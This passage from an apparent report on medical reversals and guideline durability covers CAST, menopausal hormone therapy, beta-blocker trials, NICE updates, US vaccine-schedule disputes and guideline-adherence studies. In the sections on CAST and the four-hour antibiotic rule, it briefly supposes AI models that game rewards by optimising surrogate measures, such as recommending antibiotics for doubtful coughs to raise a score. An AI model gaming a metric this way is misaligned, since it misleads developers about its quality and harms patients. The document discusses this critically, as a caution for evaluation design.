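The published reversals include both practices that guidelines recommended and practices that people often adopt on their own. Guidelines recommended the antidepressant mirtazapine as a first choice for depression at any age, but in a trial among people with Alzheimer's disease it did no better than a placebo. An AI that followed those guidelines would have given poor advice. The reversal on wearable activity trackers provides little evidence about guidelines, because people often buy trackers for themselves. In a two-year trial, dieters with a tracker lost 3.5 kg and dieters without one lost 5.9 kg.

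A few studies start from the guidelines instead. In intensive care, *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* followed treatments that had improved survival in a trial at one hospital. Of the early trials that researchers later followed up in several hospitals, guidelines cited 13 and, based on the early results, recommended or suggested seven of the treatments. Guidelines have since withdrawn support for two but still suggest the other five, even though the larger trials found no effect on mortality. Kavanagh (2012), in *Glucose in the ICU*, recounts how tight control of blood sugar also spread from one Belgian hospital's trial into guidelines and quality standards.

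Specialist societies can be slow to give up a procedure their members perform. *When taking a step back is a veritable leap forward* describes arthroscopy (keyhole joint surgery) for middle-aged and older people with knee or shoulder pain. After trials had contradicted the practice, many arthroscopy societies kept publishing guidelines and consensus statements that endorsed it, while individual surgeons were abandoning it. Such delays are one reason counts of withdrawn guideline recommendations, such as the one in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, can be much lower than counts of failed practices.

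The most direct estimate comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices* (2024), Kacew, Haslam and colleagues searched the US National Institutes of Health treatment guidelines and Food and Drug Administration recommendations, and found 224 recommendations in favour of a new practice. They then looked for randomised trials of each one and found them for 72. The trials contradicted 25 of those 72 recommendations (35%).

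The overall failure rate in this study depends heavily on the recommendations that weren't tested. The 25 failures are 35% of the tested recommendations but 11% of all 224. The true rate would be 11% if the 152 untested recommendations were all sound, and 79% if they were all mistaken. Neither extreme is plausible, but the trials alone can't narrow the range.

The pandemic figure has two further weaknesses as a guide to ordinary medicine. First, panels were writing about a new disease in an emergency, often without any trials. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation that June. Second, some of the coding is doubtful. Kacew and colleagues count anakinra, an anti-inflammatory drug, as a reversal and list a 606-patient trial called SAVE-MORE as evidence, but the trial's investigators had reported in 2021 that patients did better on anakinra,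 at least when doctors used a blood test to select those at high risk.

### CAST: a surrogate that misled experts

Most reversed practices are useless rather than harmful. Qureshi classed 63 of the 331 reversals (19%) as harmful practices that doctors had thought beneficial. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed another harmful practice in 1989, before the period covered by any of the audits.

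People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress these beats, and many cardiologists reasoned that this would prevent deaths, even in patients who had no symptoms. In a 1985 survey, *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, 65 of 118 American university cardiologists replied. They were more likely to treat such patients when the extra beats were more complex or the underlying heart disease was more severe.

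The trial's design gave the theory a good chance to succeed, because it included only patients whose surrogate endpoint, the number of extra heartbeats, had already responded to treatment. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), they recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these 1,727 entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

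In April 1989 the safety board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reviewed the deaths and found that more patients were dying on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the board found this "to its surprise". Patients had been followed for an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
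|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators continued with moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

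Doctors would have struggled to notice this in their own patients. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would have seen roughly one extra death in a year, in a group where sudden deaths were expected anyway. The investigators' 1991 report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found that fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so these gave no warning either. The extra deaths came from arrhythmias and from shock after another heart attack, and the investigators couldn't explain the mechanism.

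An AI that matched expert consensus in 1985 would have recommended these drugs for many such patients. An AI rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have done the same, because the drugs did suppress them. Investigators discovered the harm only when they compared deaths between randomly assigned groups.

### Hormone therapy after the menopause

CAST was unusually clear, but many reversals leave more room for argument. Prasad and colleagues said the reversals on their own list "by no means represent the final word", according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013). Menopausal hormone therapy, for example, is on the 2019 list, but people still disagree about how far the reversal extends.

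Doctors first prescribed hormone therapy for menopause in the 1940s, and by the 1990s it was among the most commonly prescribed treatments. Many doctors hoped it would prevent heart disease as well as relieve hot flushes, because women who took hormones had less heart disease in observational studies. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested this by assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus a progestin or to placebo. It stopped the trial in 2002 after about five years. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers than with placebo, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

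The FDA put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on the products in 2003, and prescriptions fell steeply. Critics objected that the warnings also applied to women much younger than those in the trial. Participants were 63 on average, while women usually seek treatment for hot flushes at around 50. In a companion trial of oestrogen alone, women who had had a hysterectomy had more strokes but no increase in breast cancer. Results also looked better for women in their fifties, though subgroup findings are less reliable than a trial's overall result.

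In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would have manufacturers remove the boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. It credited early treatment with large reductions in heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. Much of the evidence for those reductions is observational, and women who choose hormones may be healthier to begin with. Similar evidence had encouraged doctors to prescribe hormones in the 1990s, before the trial.

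The original reversal still stands after the labelling change. The Women's Health Initiative investigators concluded in 2013 that hormone therapy isn't appropriate for preventing chronic disease, and the FDA hasn't approved it for preventing heart disease or dementia. The official view of the risk changed for women of about 50 with troublesome symptoms, whom the trial had represented poorly. An AI that learned only that "trials reversed hormone therapy" could wrongly discourage these women from a treatment that works for hot flushes.

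### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Recent trials of beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, show how quickly a reversal can become more complicated. Guidelines have recommended these drugs after a heart attack for decades, largely because of trials from the 1980s. At that time, doctors did not routinely reopen blocked arteries with stents or prescribe statins, and many patients in the trials had badly damaged hearts.

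Three trials, REDUCE-AMI, REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, have since tested the drugs under modern care. They recruited patients according to ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A value of 50% or more is roughly normal. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 favours beta-blockers.

| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main outcome with beta-blocker | Main outcome without | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
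|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | 5,020 | 50% or more | 7.9% | 8.3% | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT, 2025 | 8,438 | above 40% | 22.5 per 1,000 patients a year | 21.7 per 1,000 patients a year | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 2025 | 5,574 | 40% or more | 14.2% | 16.3% | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |

An auditor using Herrera-Perez's rules would have recorded a tentative reversal after REDUCE-AMI, and REBOOT would have strengthened it. BETAMI-DANBLOCK, whose results came out on the same day as REBOOT's, would have counted as a reaffirmation. The trials measured somewhat different outcomes, which may explain part of the difference in results. REDUCE-AMI counted deaths and new heart attacks. REBOOT added hospital admissions for heart failure, and BETAMI-DANBLOCK also included strokes, unplanned procedures to reopen arteries and dangerous arrhythmias.

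Researchers then pooled the individual patients' records from these and other trials. Among 17,801 people with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, beta-blockers made no clear difference to the combined risk of death, heart attack and heart failure (hazard ratio 0.97, interval 0.87 to 1.07). Among 1,885 people between 40% and 49%, they lowered it by about a quarter (0.75, interval 0.58 to 0.97). That benefit is less certain than it looks, because the group is much smaller and the interval comes close to 1. Still, the best current reading is that the old advice holds for patients with mild damage but not for those whose hearts pump normally.

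Patients already taking a beta-blocker after a heart attack must decide whether to stop. In the French ABYSS trial (2024), investigators assigned 3,698 people to stop or continue the drug at least six months after a heart attack. Of those who stopped, 23.8% died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for a cardiovascular problem, compared with 21.1% of those who continued. Hospital admissions accounted for most of the difference, and the investigators couldn't show that stopping was as safe as continuing. A grader that marks "prescribe a beta-blocker after a heart attack" as right or wrong will therefore misjudge some answers, unless the case states the patient's ejection fraction and whether the patient already takes the drug.

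## How long guideline recommendations last

In trial audits, researchers count the practices that failed. They can also compare two editions of a guideline and record what happened to each recommendation. The result matters to developers because an answer key based on one edition goes out of date when the next committee changes the advice.

### Strong recommendations in cardiology

Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) extracted all 619 Class I recommendations, the strongest kind, from 11 ACC/AHA guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. Four reviewers looked for each recommendation in the guideline's next edition, published between 2006 and 2013. The new editions kept 495 (80.0%) and downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%). The other 67 (10.8%) had no counterpart in the new editions.

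The 9.2% includes recommendations that committees softened from "should" to "may be reasonable", which still support the treatment. It also includes recommendations that committees changed to advise against the treatment, so outright reversals are at most 9.2%.

For 448 of the recommendations, the reviewers also knew the level of evidence. The last column of the table gives the odds that a recommendation was downgraded, reversed or omitted, relative to one in the same guideline that was backed by several trials.

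| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept | Downgraded, reversed or omitted | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1 (reference) |
| One trial, or observational data | 81.0% | 19.0% | 3.49 (1.45 to 8.41) |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% | 26.3% | 3.14 (1.69 to 5.85) |

The 9.5% in the top row combines the 3.8% of recommendations that were downgraded or reversed with the 5.7% that were omitted, according to a summary from NEJM. The clearer difference in durability is between recommendations backed by several trials and those backed by less evidence, because the odds ratios for the two lower rows are almost the same. The percentages alone seem to show durability falling steadily as evidence weakens.

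2 Minute Medicine's *Durability of cardiology clinical practice guidelines varies with level of evidence* reports that downgrades were most common for recommendations based on one trial or observational data, while omissions were most common for those based on opinion. A likely reason is that a committee can reassess a study but has little to reassess when a recommendation rested on opinion.

The share of recommendations kept also varied between guidelines, from 15.4% to 94.1%. The lowest figure has a confidence interval of 1.9% to 45.4%, so that guideline must have had very few Class I recommendations.

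An AI that had learned the old editions perfectly would have disagreed with the new ones on 57 of the 552 recommendations that still had a counterpart, or about 10%. A test based on the new editions would not cover the 67 recommendations they omitted, so the AI could keep giving that advice without lowering its score.

### Eleven reversals in gastroenterology

Outright reversals appear to be rare. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* searched the guidelines of 20 societies from 1990 to 2019 and found 11 reversals across 129 topics with at least two guideline editions. The share of individual recommendations reversed must be much smaller than 11 in 129, since one guideline can contain dozens.

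The researchers used a narrow definition, which required the new edition to advise against the practice and offer nothing in its place. This excluded treatments that were replaced by better ones and treatments that the committee silently dropped. The researchers didn't always apply the definition strictly. One of the 11 is a liver society's decision to treat morbid obesity as a relative barrier to a transplant instead of an absolute one, which softens the old advice without contradicting it.

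Pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis, accounts for two of the 11. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it, citing one trial in which fewer patients died on the drug than on placebo. In 2018 the college withdrew its support, citing nine trials in which the drug did not improve short-term survival. The European liver association withdrew its recommendation the same year.

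Other recommendations changed on much less evidence. In 2003 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended antibiotics before some procedures to protect high-risk patients from a heart infection, citing only an American Heart Association guideline. In 2008 it dropped the advice, citing only the association's newer guideline. A developer who checked an AI's answer against both societies' guidelines in 2005 would have counted two endorsements, although the endoscopy society was only repeating the heart association's advice. Another society changed its advice on heart catheters in acute liver failure between editions and cited no studies for it in either one.

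### What it means for a recommendation to survive

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, labels its updates in a way that shows whether a committee checked the evidence before keeping a recommendation. Comparing the texts of two editions can't show this. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) used those labels to follow 1,106 recommendations from nine guidelines into their next editions, a median of 7.2 years later.

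| What NICE did with the original recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left it alone without a formal review of the evidence | 783 | 70.8% |
| Made a small amendment without reviewing the evidence | 94 | 8.5% |
| Deleted it | 124 | 11.2% |
| Reviewed the evidence and replaced it | 78 | 7.1% |
| Reviewed the evidence and kept it | 27 | 2.4% |

Judged by wording alone, up to 904 of these recommendations (82%) would count as kept, almost the same share as in cardiology. NICE had formally reviewed the evidence for only 27 of the 904. NICE probably thought some of the others were safe to leave, and the cardiology committees may have checked more of theirs.

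When NICE reviewed the evidence and kept the topic, it replaced 78 of 105 recommendations (74%). This figure doesn't show how much of the unreviewed advice was wrong, because committees tend to review areas where they expect a change, and some replacements changed only the wording. NICE explained 33 of the replacements, attributing 21 to new evidence and 11 to a change in writing style.

NICE explained only 81 of its 296 amendments, deletions and replacements. It explained deletions least often, giving reasons for about 13 of 124. The most common reason was that the recommendation fell outside the guideline's scope, which doesn't indicate whether the advice was good.

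A more direct way to find outdated advice is to search for new studies without waiting for the committee. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* describes such a search for 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, covering roughly four to five years of research. The search returned 39,136 references, 69 of them key, and identified 25 recommendations (22%) that potentially needed updating.

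### How much of the advice rests on trials

Recommendations backed by several trials (Level A) may last longest, but they are a minority in cardiology. Gomes and colleagues found that 14.1% of recommendations in the European and American cardiology guidelines of 2013 to 2024 were Level A, while 46% were Level C. The Level A share barely changed over the 12 years, and it was only 3% to 9% in guidelines on heart rhythm, heart valves and congenital disease.

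An earlier review, *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019), covers guidelines from 2008 to 2018, so the two periods partly overlap. It compared guidelines with their previous editions. The share of recommendations rated Level A fell from 11.7% to 9.0% in the median American guideline and from 17.6% to 15.1% in the median European one. Committees also wrote recommendations on new questions, which can lower that share, but the number at Level A didn't rise either, even though cardiologists ran many trials in those years.

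These shares depend on what a committee chooses to grade. *Systematic analysis of levels of evidence supporting American Academy of Ophthalmology* found that the share of top-level recommendations rose from 9% to 88% between editions of 23 of the academy's guidelines, mostly because the academy stopped grading most of the others. The number of graded recommendations fell from 1,254 to 94, and the number at the top level fell from 114 to 83. A developer who looked only at the percentage could mistake this for a large improvement in the evidence.

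### Why reversals look rarer here than in the trial audits

In the audits of medical journals, 13% to 40% of tests of established practice ended in reversal. Those rates are compatible with the much lower ones here, because the audits count only practices that somebody tested. Studies of guideline editions divide by all the recommendations, most of which no trial has examined in the meantime. Even when a trial contradicts a recommendation, the committee has to notice, and then has to say so openly:

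visible reversals = share tested × share of tests that fail × share of failures that the next edition openly reverses

Suppose a guideline has 200 recommendations. Before the next edition, trials test 20 of them, and five fail. In the new edition, the committee advises against two of the five, deletes two without comment and leaves one in place. Someone reviewing the trials would report that 25% of the tested recommendations failed (5 of 20), while someone comparing the editions would report that the committee reversed 1% of its recommendations (2 of 200).

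Fanaroff and colleagues compared 16 American cardiology guidelines with their earlier editions and found that the total number of recommendations had fallen from 3,154 to 2,159. Committees probably cut most of the missing 995 to shorten or merge the text, but they could also have dropped many failed recommendations without saying so.

Revision is also slow. The American cardiology societies have generally aimed to rewrite each guideline about every five years, with smaller updates in between. Gomes and colleagues scored guidelines from 1 to 7 on how well they described an updating procedure. European guidelines averaged 1.0 and American ones 2.7. In an editorial on Neuman's study, Paul Shekelle argued that societies would need a change of mindset as well as more money to keep guidelines current, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice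 Guidelines Over Time* (2014). Some committees also keep advice after contrary evidence appears, as with the five intensive-care treatments that guidelines still suggest.

### What the level of evidence predicts

In Neuman's figures, recommendations without several trials behind them were more than twice as likely to be lost by the next edition, so a developer could recheck those parts of an answer key first. But the pattern doesn't hold in NICE's COVID-19 guidelines.

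NICE ran its COVID-19 guidelines as "living" guidelines. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and could change one recommendation without reopening the whole document. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022 and measured how long each lasted before it was updated or withdrawn. The median was 739 days, both overall and for recommendations based on committee consensus, but 321 days for those based on quantitative studies. Much of the consensus advice was about how to organise services, but even among treatment recommendations, those based on consensus lasted longer, with a median of 354 days compared with 205 for those based on quantitative studies.

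So the advice with better evidence changed sooner, the opposite of the pattern in cardiology. The quantitative group had only 60 recommendations, and even a corrected link could count as an update, so the exact figures may be unreliable. A plausible explanation for the difference is that trials of COVID-19 drugs ran throughout the period, and NICE had reason to revise its drug advice after each result. Drug recommendations lasted a median of 335 days, against 775 for other treatments. In cardiology, a Level A recommendation usually came after the main trials were over.

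A recommendation can therefore last because trials keep confirming it, or because nobody has tested it. In 1988, no trial had contradicted the advice to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and an observer could have taken that as a sign that the advice was sound. Correct advice can also disappear, for instance when a committee narrows a guideline's scope. An AI trained to predict which recommendations the next edition will keep would learn a lot about how committees make decisions, but not necessarily which treatments help patients.

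### When guidelines disagree at the same moment

Even when guidelines are current, a developer may have to choose between them. Fanaroff and colleagues found 17 heart topics on which both the European and American societies had a current guideline. The Europeans rated 13.3% of their recommendations on those topics Level A and the Americans 7.5%, although they drew on similar evidence. The level assigned therefore depends partly on a committee's judgement.

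Disagreement over childhood vaccines in the United States is far more serious. Before 2025, a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive each vaccine. The panel typically studied a vaccine for one to two years before it was licensed, according to *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.* from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Its decisions influenced who could get a vaccine and whether insurers paid for it.

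Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who helped lead the anti-vaccine movement for years, became health secretary in 2025 and appointed his own choices to the CDC's vaccine advisory panel. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports that the CDC announced early in 2026 that it would cut the number of immunizations it recommended for children from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors, sued along with other medical groups. In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the schedule changes and also blocked Kennedy's appointments to the panel.

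President Trump then signed an executive order on August 10, 2026 that repeated several of the blocked changes. It also recommended splitting the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three injections and giving childhood vaccines at separate appointments when possible. Trump suggested that the number or timing of vaccines might contribute to autism, though decades of studies have found no link (Ungar, *Doctors say Trump's vaccine order will raise fears, cause confusion*, 2026). The Academy objected that the order lacked scientific backing and would leave children vulnerable to preventable diseases (TPR, *Trump order scales back childhood vaccines, drawing pediatricians’ opposition*, 2026).

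The dispute was before a federal appeals court in October. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that a government lawyer told the judges the vaccine panel couldn't meet because the court might block any new members too. The judges had doubts about the lower court's order, and one said he couldn't tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

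The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own childhood vaccine schedule, based on a continuing review of the research, and it conflicts with the CDC's revised schedule. For example, the Academy still recommends the flu vaccine for every child, but the CDC no longer does.

A system told to follow "the" American vaccine guideline could therefore use the CDC's earlier schedule, the revision that the judge blocked, the version in the president's order or the Academy's schedule, and its score would depend on which it used. An answer that recommends only the 11 immunizations on the shorter CDC list would cover all of that list but only 65% of the 17 on the earlier one. An answer that recommends all 17 would get full marks against both lists if the grader checked only for missing items, as many rubrics mostly do.

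A medical AI that always followed government recommendations would change its advice whenever officials changed theirs, with or without new evidence. This approach still has some merit, since official recommendations can affect insurance coverage and doctors need to know them. Always following specialist societies has a different weakness, because societies can defend their members' procedures long after trials have contradicted them, as happened with arthroscopy.

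A more useful answer would name each body, give the date and legal status of its advice, and report the evidence on the point in dispute. Sometimes that evidence strongly favors one side. For example, if a parent asks whether the combined MMR vaccine is safe, the system can cite rigorous studies and years of monitoring that support its safety, regardless of how the courts rule on the panel.

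## Do patients whose care follows guidelines do better?

Researchers have tried to use medical records to find out whether patients fare better when their care follows guidelines, since how long a recommendation lasts doesn't show this. They list the steps that guidelines recommend, see which patients received them, and compare outcomes between patients whose care followed the list closely and the rest.

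### How often care follows guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid base their figure of 55% to 60% for doctors' concordance with guidelines on two large surveys. For the American survey, *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), McGlynn, Asch and colleagues telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas and obtained medical records for 6,712 of them. Nurses then checked two years of care against 439 indicators. Staff physicians had drawn these from national guidelines and the medical literature, and expert panels had approved them. Participants received 54.9% of the recommended care overall, 78.7% for cataracts and 10.5% for alcohol dependence.

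Omissions were much more common than excesses. The researchers found that 46.3% of participants went without recommended care, while 11.3% received care that was not recommended and could have harmed them. Some of the care counted as omitted was probably given but not recorded. Charts recorded a flu vaccination for 15% of elderly participants, but 85% said they had had one. The researchers accepted the participants' word on vaccinations, and estimated that another way of collecting the data might have raised the overall score by up to 10 points.

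Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012), in *CareTrack*, used a similar method in Australia and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 encounters. They had asked 319 experts to review their indicators, and 45 replied. None of the 69 people approached as general practitioners replied, although about two-thirds of the encounters took place in general practices. Some standards were also far from usual practice. Doctors used four recommended risk calculators in only 1% of the cases that called for them, which lowered their agreement with the standards whether or not any patient was harmed.

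Neither survey measured how much the missing care would have improved patients' health. McGlynn and colleagues counted it as a serious failing that only 45% of heart attack patients received a beta-blocker. Recent beta-blocker trials suggest that the same omission would matter much less today for patients whose hearts pump normally.

### Hospitals with higher and lower concordance

In 2006 the journal *JAMA* published two studies of hospital care, ten weeks apart, that seem to disagree about whether concordance matters.

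*Association Between Hospital Process Performance and Outcomes* (Peterson, Roe and colleagues, 2006) used a registry of patients with chest pain from a narrowed or partly blocked heart artery, most of whom were having a heart attack. The study scored 350 American hospitals on nine Class I treatments, four due in the first 24 hours and five at discharge. Overall, the hospitals gave the recommended treatment in 74% of eligible instances.

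| | Lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Median concordance | 63% | 82% |
| Patients | 12,329 | 18,827 |
| Deaths in hospital | 784 (6.4%) | 786 (4.2%) |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of dying were 19% lower in the highest-scoring quarter (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.97).

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) compared 962 hospitals on the US government's published heart attack measures, such as giving aspirin and reopening the artery quickly. Together, these measures explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in 30-day death rates.

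The two results are closer than they look. In the first study, the correlation between hospitals' concordance and their death rates was −0.30. Squaring that gives the share of the variation explained, 9%, which is close to the other study's 6%. Peterson's team reported how steeply deaths fell as concordance rose, and Bradley's team reported how widely hospitals varied around that trend. Concordance could therefore matter to patients and still be a poor way to identify the safest hospital. A low share also doesn't show that the treatments fail, because if nearly every hospital gives aspirin, for example, aspirin can't explain why their death rates differ.

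It is harder to say whether concordance caused the lower death rate. Of the nine treatments, clopidogrel at discharge had the strongest correlation with a hospital's death rate (−0.36). Only patients who survive their stay get a discharge prescription, so these prescriptions can't have prevented deaths in hospital. Peterson and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that concordance may partly reflect a hospital's culture and general quality.

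Early use of glycoprotein inhibitors, a class of intravenous anti-clotting drugs, was close behind at −0.34. In 2009, a randomised trial called EARLY ACS found that routinely giving one of these drugs, eptifibatide, before an angiogram was no better than waiting to see who needed it, and caused more bleeding. So one of the practices that most distinguished the hospitals with fewer deaths may have done little to prevent deaths. Companies that sold clopidogrel and eptifibatide funded the registry but took no direct part in the analysis.

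The size of the gap also depends heavily on which patients the researchers compare. Before adjustment, the odds of dying were 36% lower in the highest-scoring hospitals. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar recorded differences cut this to 19%. The analysis also left out patients whom hospitals had transferred elsewhere, which distorts the comparison because small hospitals tend to transfer their healthier patients first and keep the sickest. Among hospitals that could perform bypass surgery, and so transferred few patients, the death rates were 4.4% and 3.7%, a gap of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 among all the hospitals.

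### How a useless treatment can look good

Confounding by indication can also make a useless drug look beneficial, because doctors often hold back a recommended drug from their frailest patients.

Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for all 1,000 patients with some condition, and the drug does nothing. Half the patients are robust, with a 5% risk of dying, and the other half are frail, with a 20% risk. Doctors worry about side effects, so they prescribe the drug to 80% of the robust patients and only 20% of the frail ones.

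| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 robust patients | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 500 frail patients | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 40 (8%) | 500 | 85 (17%) |

Patients whose care followed the guideline died at less than half the rate of the others. A researcher who knew which patients were frail could analyze them separately, and would find the same death rates whether or not care followed the guideline, 20% for frail patients and 5% for the rest. But frailty is often missing from the records, and statistical adjustment can't correct for it when it is.

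Comparing whole hospitals doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If doctors everywhere prescribe in this way, a hospital with 800 robust and 200 frail patients will have a concordance of 68% and a death rate of 8%. One with 400 robust and 600 frail patients will have a concordance of 44% and a death rate of 14%. The first hospital looks more careful and safer, although doctors at both prescribe in the same way and the drug is still useless. Real hospitals also differ in other ways. A hospital whose staff remember to give aspirin probably also has enough nurses and prompt reading of test results, which help patients whatever the guideline recommends.

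Fonarow and colleagues (2007) tested five official performance measures for heart failure care on nearly 6,000 American patients. According to the medical news site MDedge, none of the five predicted who would die in the 60 to 90 days after leaving hospital. Only one, a prescription for an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug, was associated with a lower combined rate of death and readmission. The other measures included giving patients discharge instructions and advising smokers to quit, which a hospital can record without changing much for the patient. In *Process of Care Performance Measures and Long-Term Outcomes*, Patterson, Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found no link between a hospital's combined score on such measures and death within a year among 22,750 Medicare patients (hazard ratio 1.00).

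In Fonarow's study, eligible patients who went home with a beta-blocker, which was not one of the five measures, had 49% lower mortality than those who went home without one. The drugs surely caused some of that difference, because randomised trials have shown that beta-blockers cut deaths by about a third in patients whose hearts pump weakly. But *Evidence-based beta blocker use associated with lower heart failure readmission and mortality*, a study of Medicare patients, gives reason to doubt that they caused all of it. Patients using the drugs had an 83% lower risk of death in the first three days out of hospital, far more than the trials would predict. After the first week, their risk was 31% lower, which is close to the trial results.

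Beta-blockers are very unlikely to save that many lives in three days. More likely, doctors didn't prescribe them to patients who were close to death, or some patients died before they could fill the prescription. The difference remained even after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses, nursing home residence, earlier hospital stays and about a dozen other factors.

### The four-hour antibiotic rule

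Mistaking this kind of association for an effect does more damage when officials base a target on it. In the early 2000s, Medicare and the main accreditor of American hospitals began scoring hospitals on how many of their pneumonia patients received an antibiotic within four hours of arrival. The main support came from patient records. Houck, Bratzler and colleagues studied 13,771 older patients in *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes for Medicare Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2004). Of those treated within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later.

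Prompt treatment may have saved some of these patients. But pneumonia can be hard to recognise in old people, who may arrive confused and without a cough or fever. Doctors take longer to treat such patients, who may also be more likely to die for reasons unrelated to the delay.

The deadline gave emergency doctors a reason to treat patients before diagnosing them. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients whom one hospital admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003, before the rule took hold there, with those it admitted in 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, which improved the hospital's score. But the share who still had a diagnosis of pneumonia at the end of their stay fell from 76% to 59%, so more of the patients being treated for pneumonia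 didn't have it.

In 2007 two American specialist societies dropped the fixed deadline from their joint guideline and advised giving the first dose in the emergency department. Officials lengthened the window to six hours and later withdrew the measure.

An AI rewarded on the same measure could also learn to recommend antibiotics for anyone with a cough and a doubtful X-ray. This would raise its score, and a developer who looked only at the score would think the AI had improved.

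### When doctors depart from guidelines on purpose

Closer adherence to guidelines should help patients if doctors depart from them through ignorance or haste, but it could do harm if doctors depart from them because they know something about the patient that the guideline leaves out. Several groups of economists have tried to tell these cases apart.

Emily Cuddy and Janet Currie found evidence in *Rules vs. Discretion* (2020) that departing from guidelines can harm patients. They used insurance claims to follow American adolescents after a first episode of mental illness. Those whose initial drug treatment broke professional guidelines later had more self-harm and emergency care. But sicker teenagers may be more likely to receive unusual prescriptions, and the claims contain little about how ill a patient seemed to the doctor. It is therefore somewhat uncertain how much of the harm came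 from the drugs.

Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, asked whether patients with better access to medical knowledge follow guidelines more closely. They used Swedish records to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines on medicines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Otherwise similar patients who were doctors or had a close relative who was one followed them 3.8 percentage points less often.

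That result makes it less likely that most departures come from ignorance, since a family with a doctor in it can easily find out what a guideline recommends. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that doctors take a more personal approach with their own relatives. Doctors may also be overconfident, or dislike taking pills as much as anyone else. The study didn't test whether the patients with medical relatives ended up healthier, so we can't tell from it whether their departures were wise.

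### Blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat

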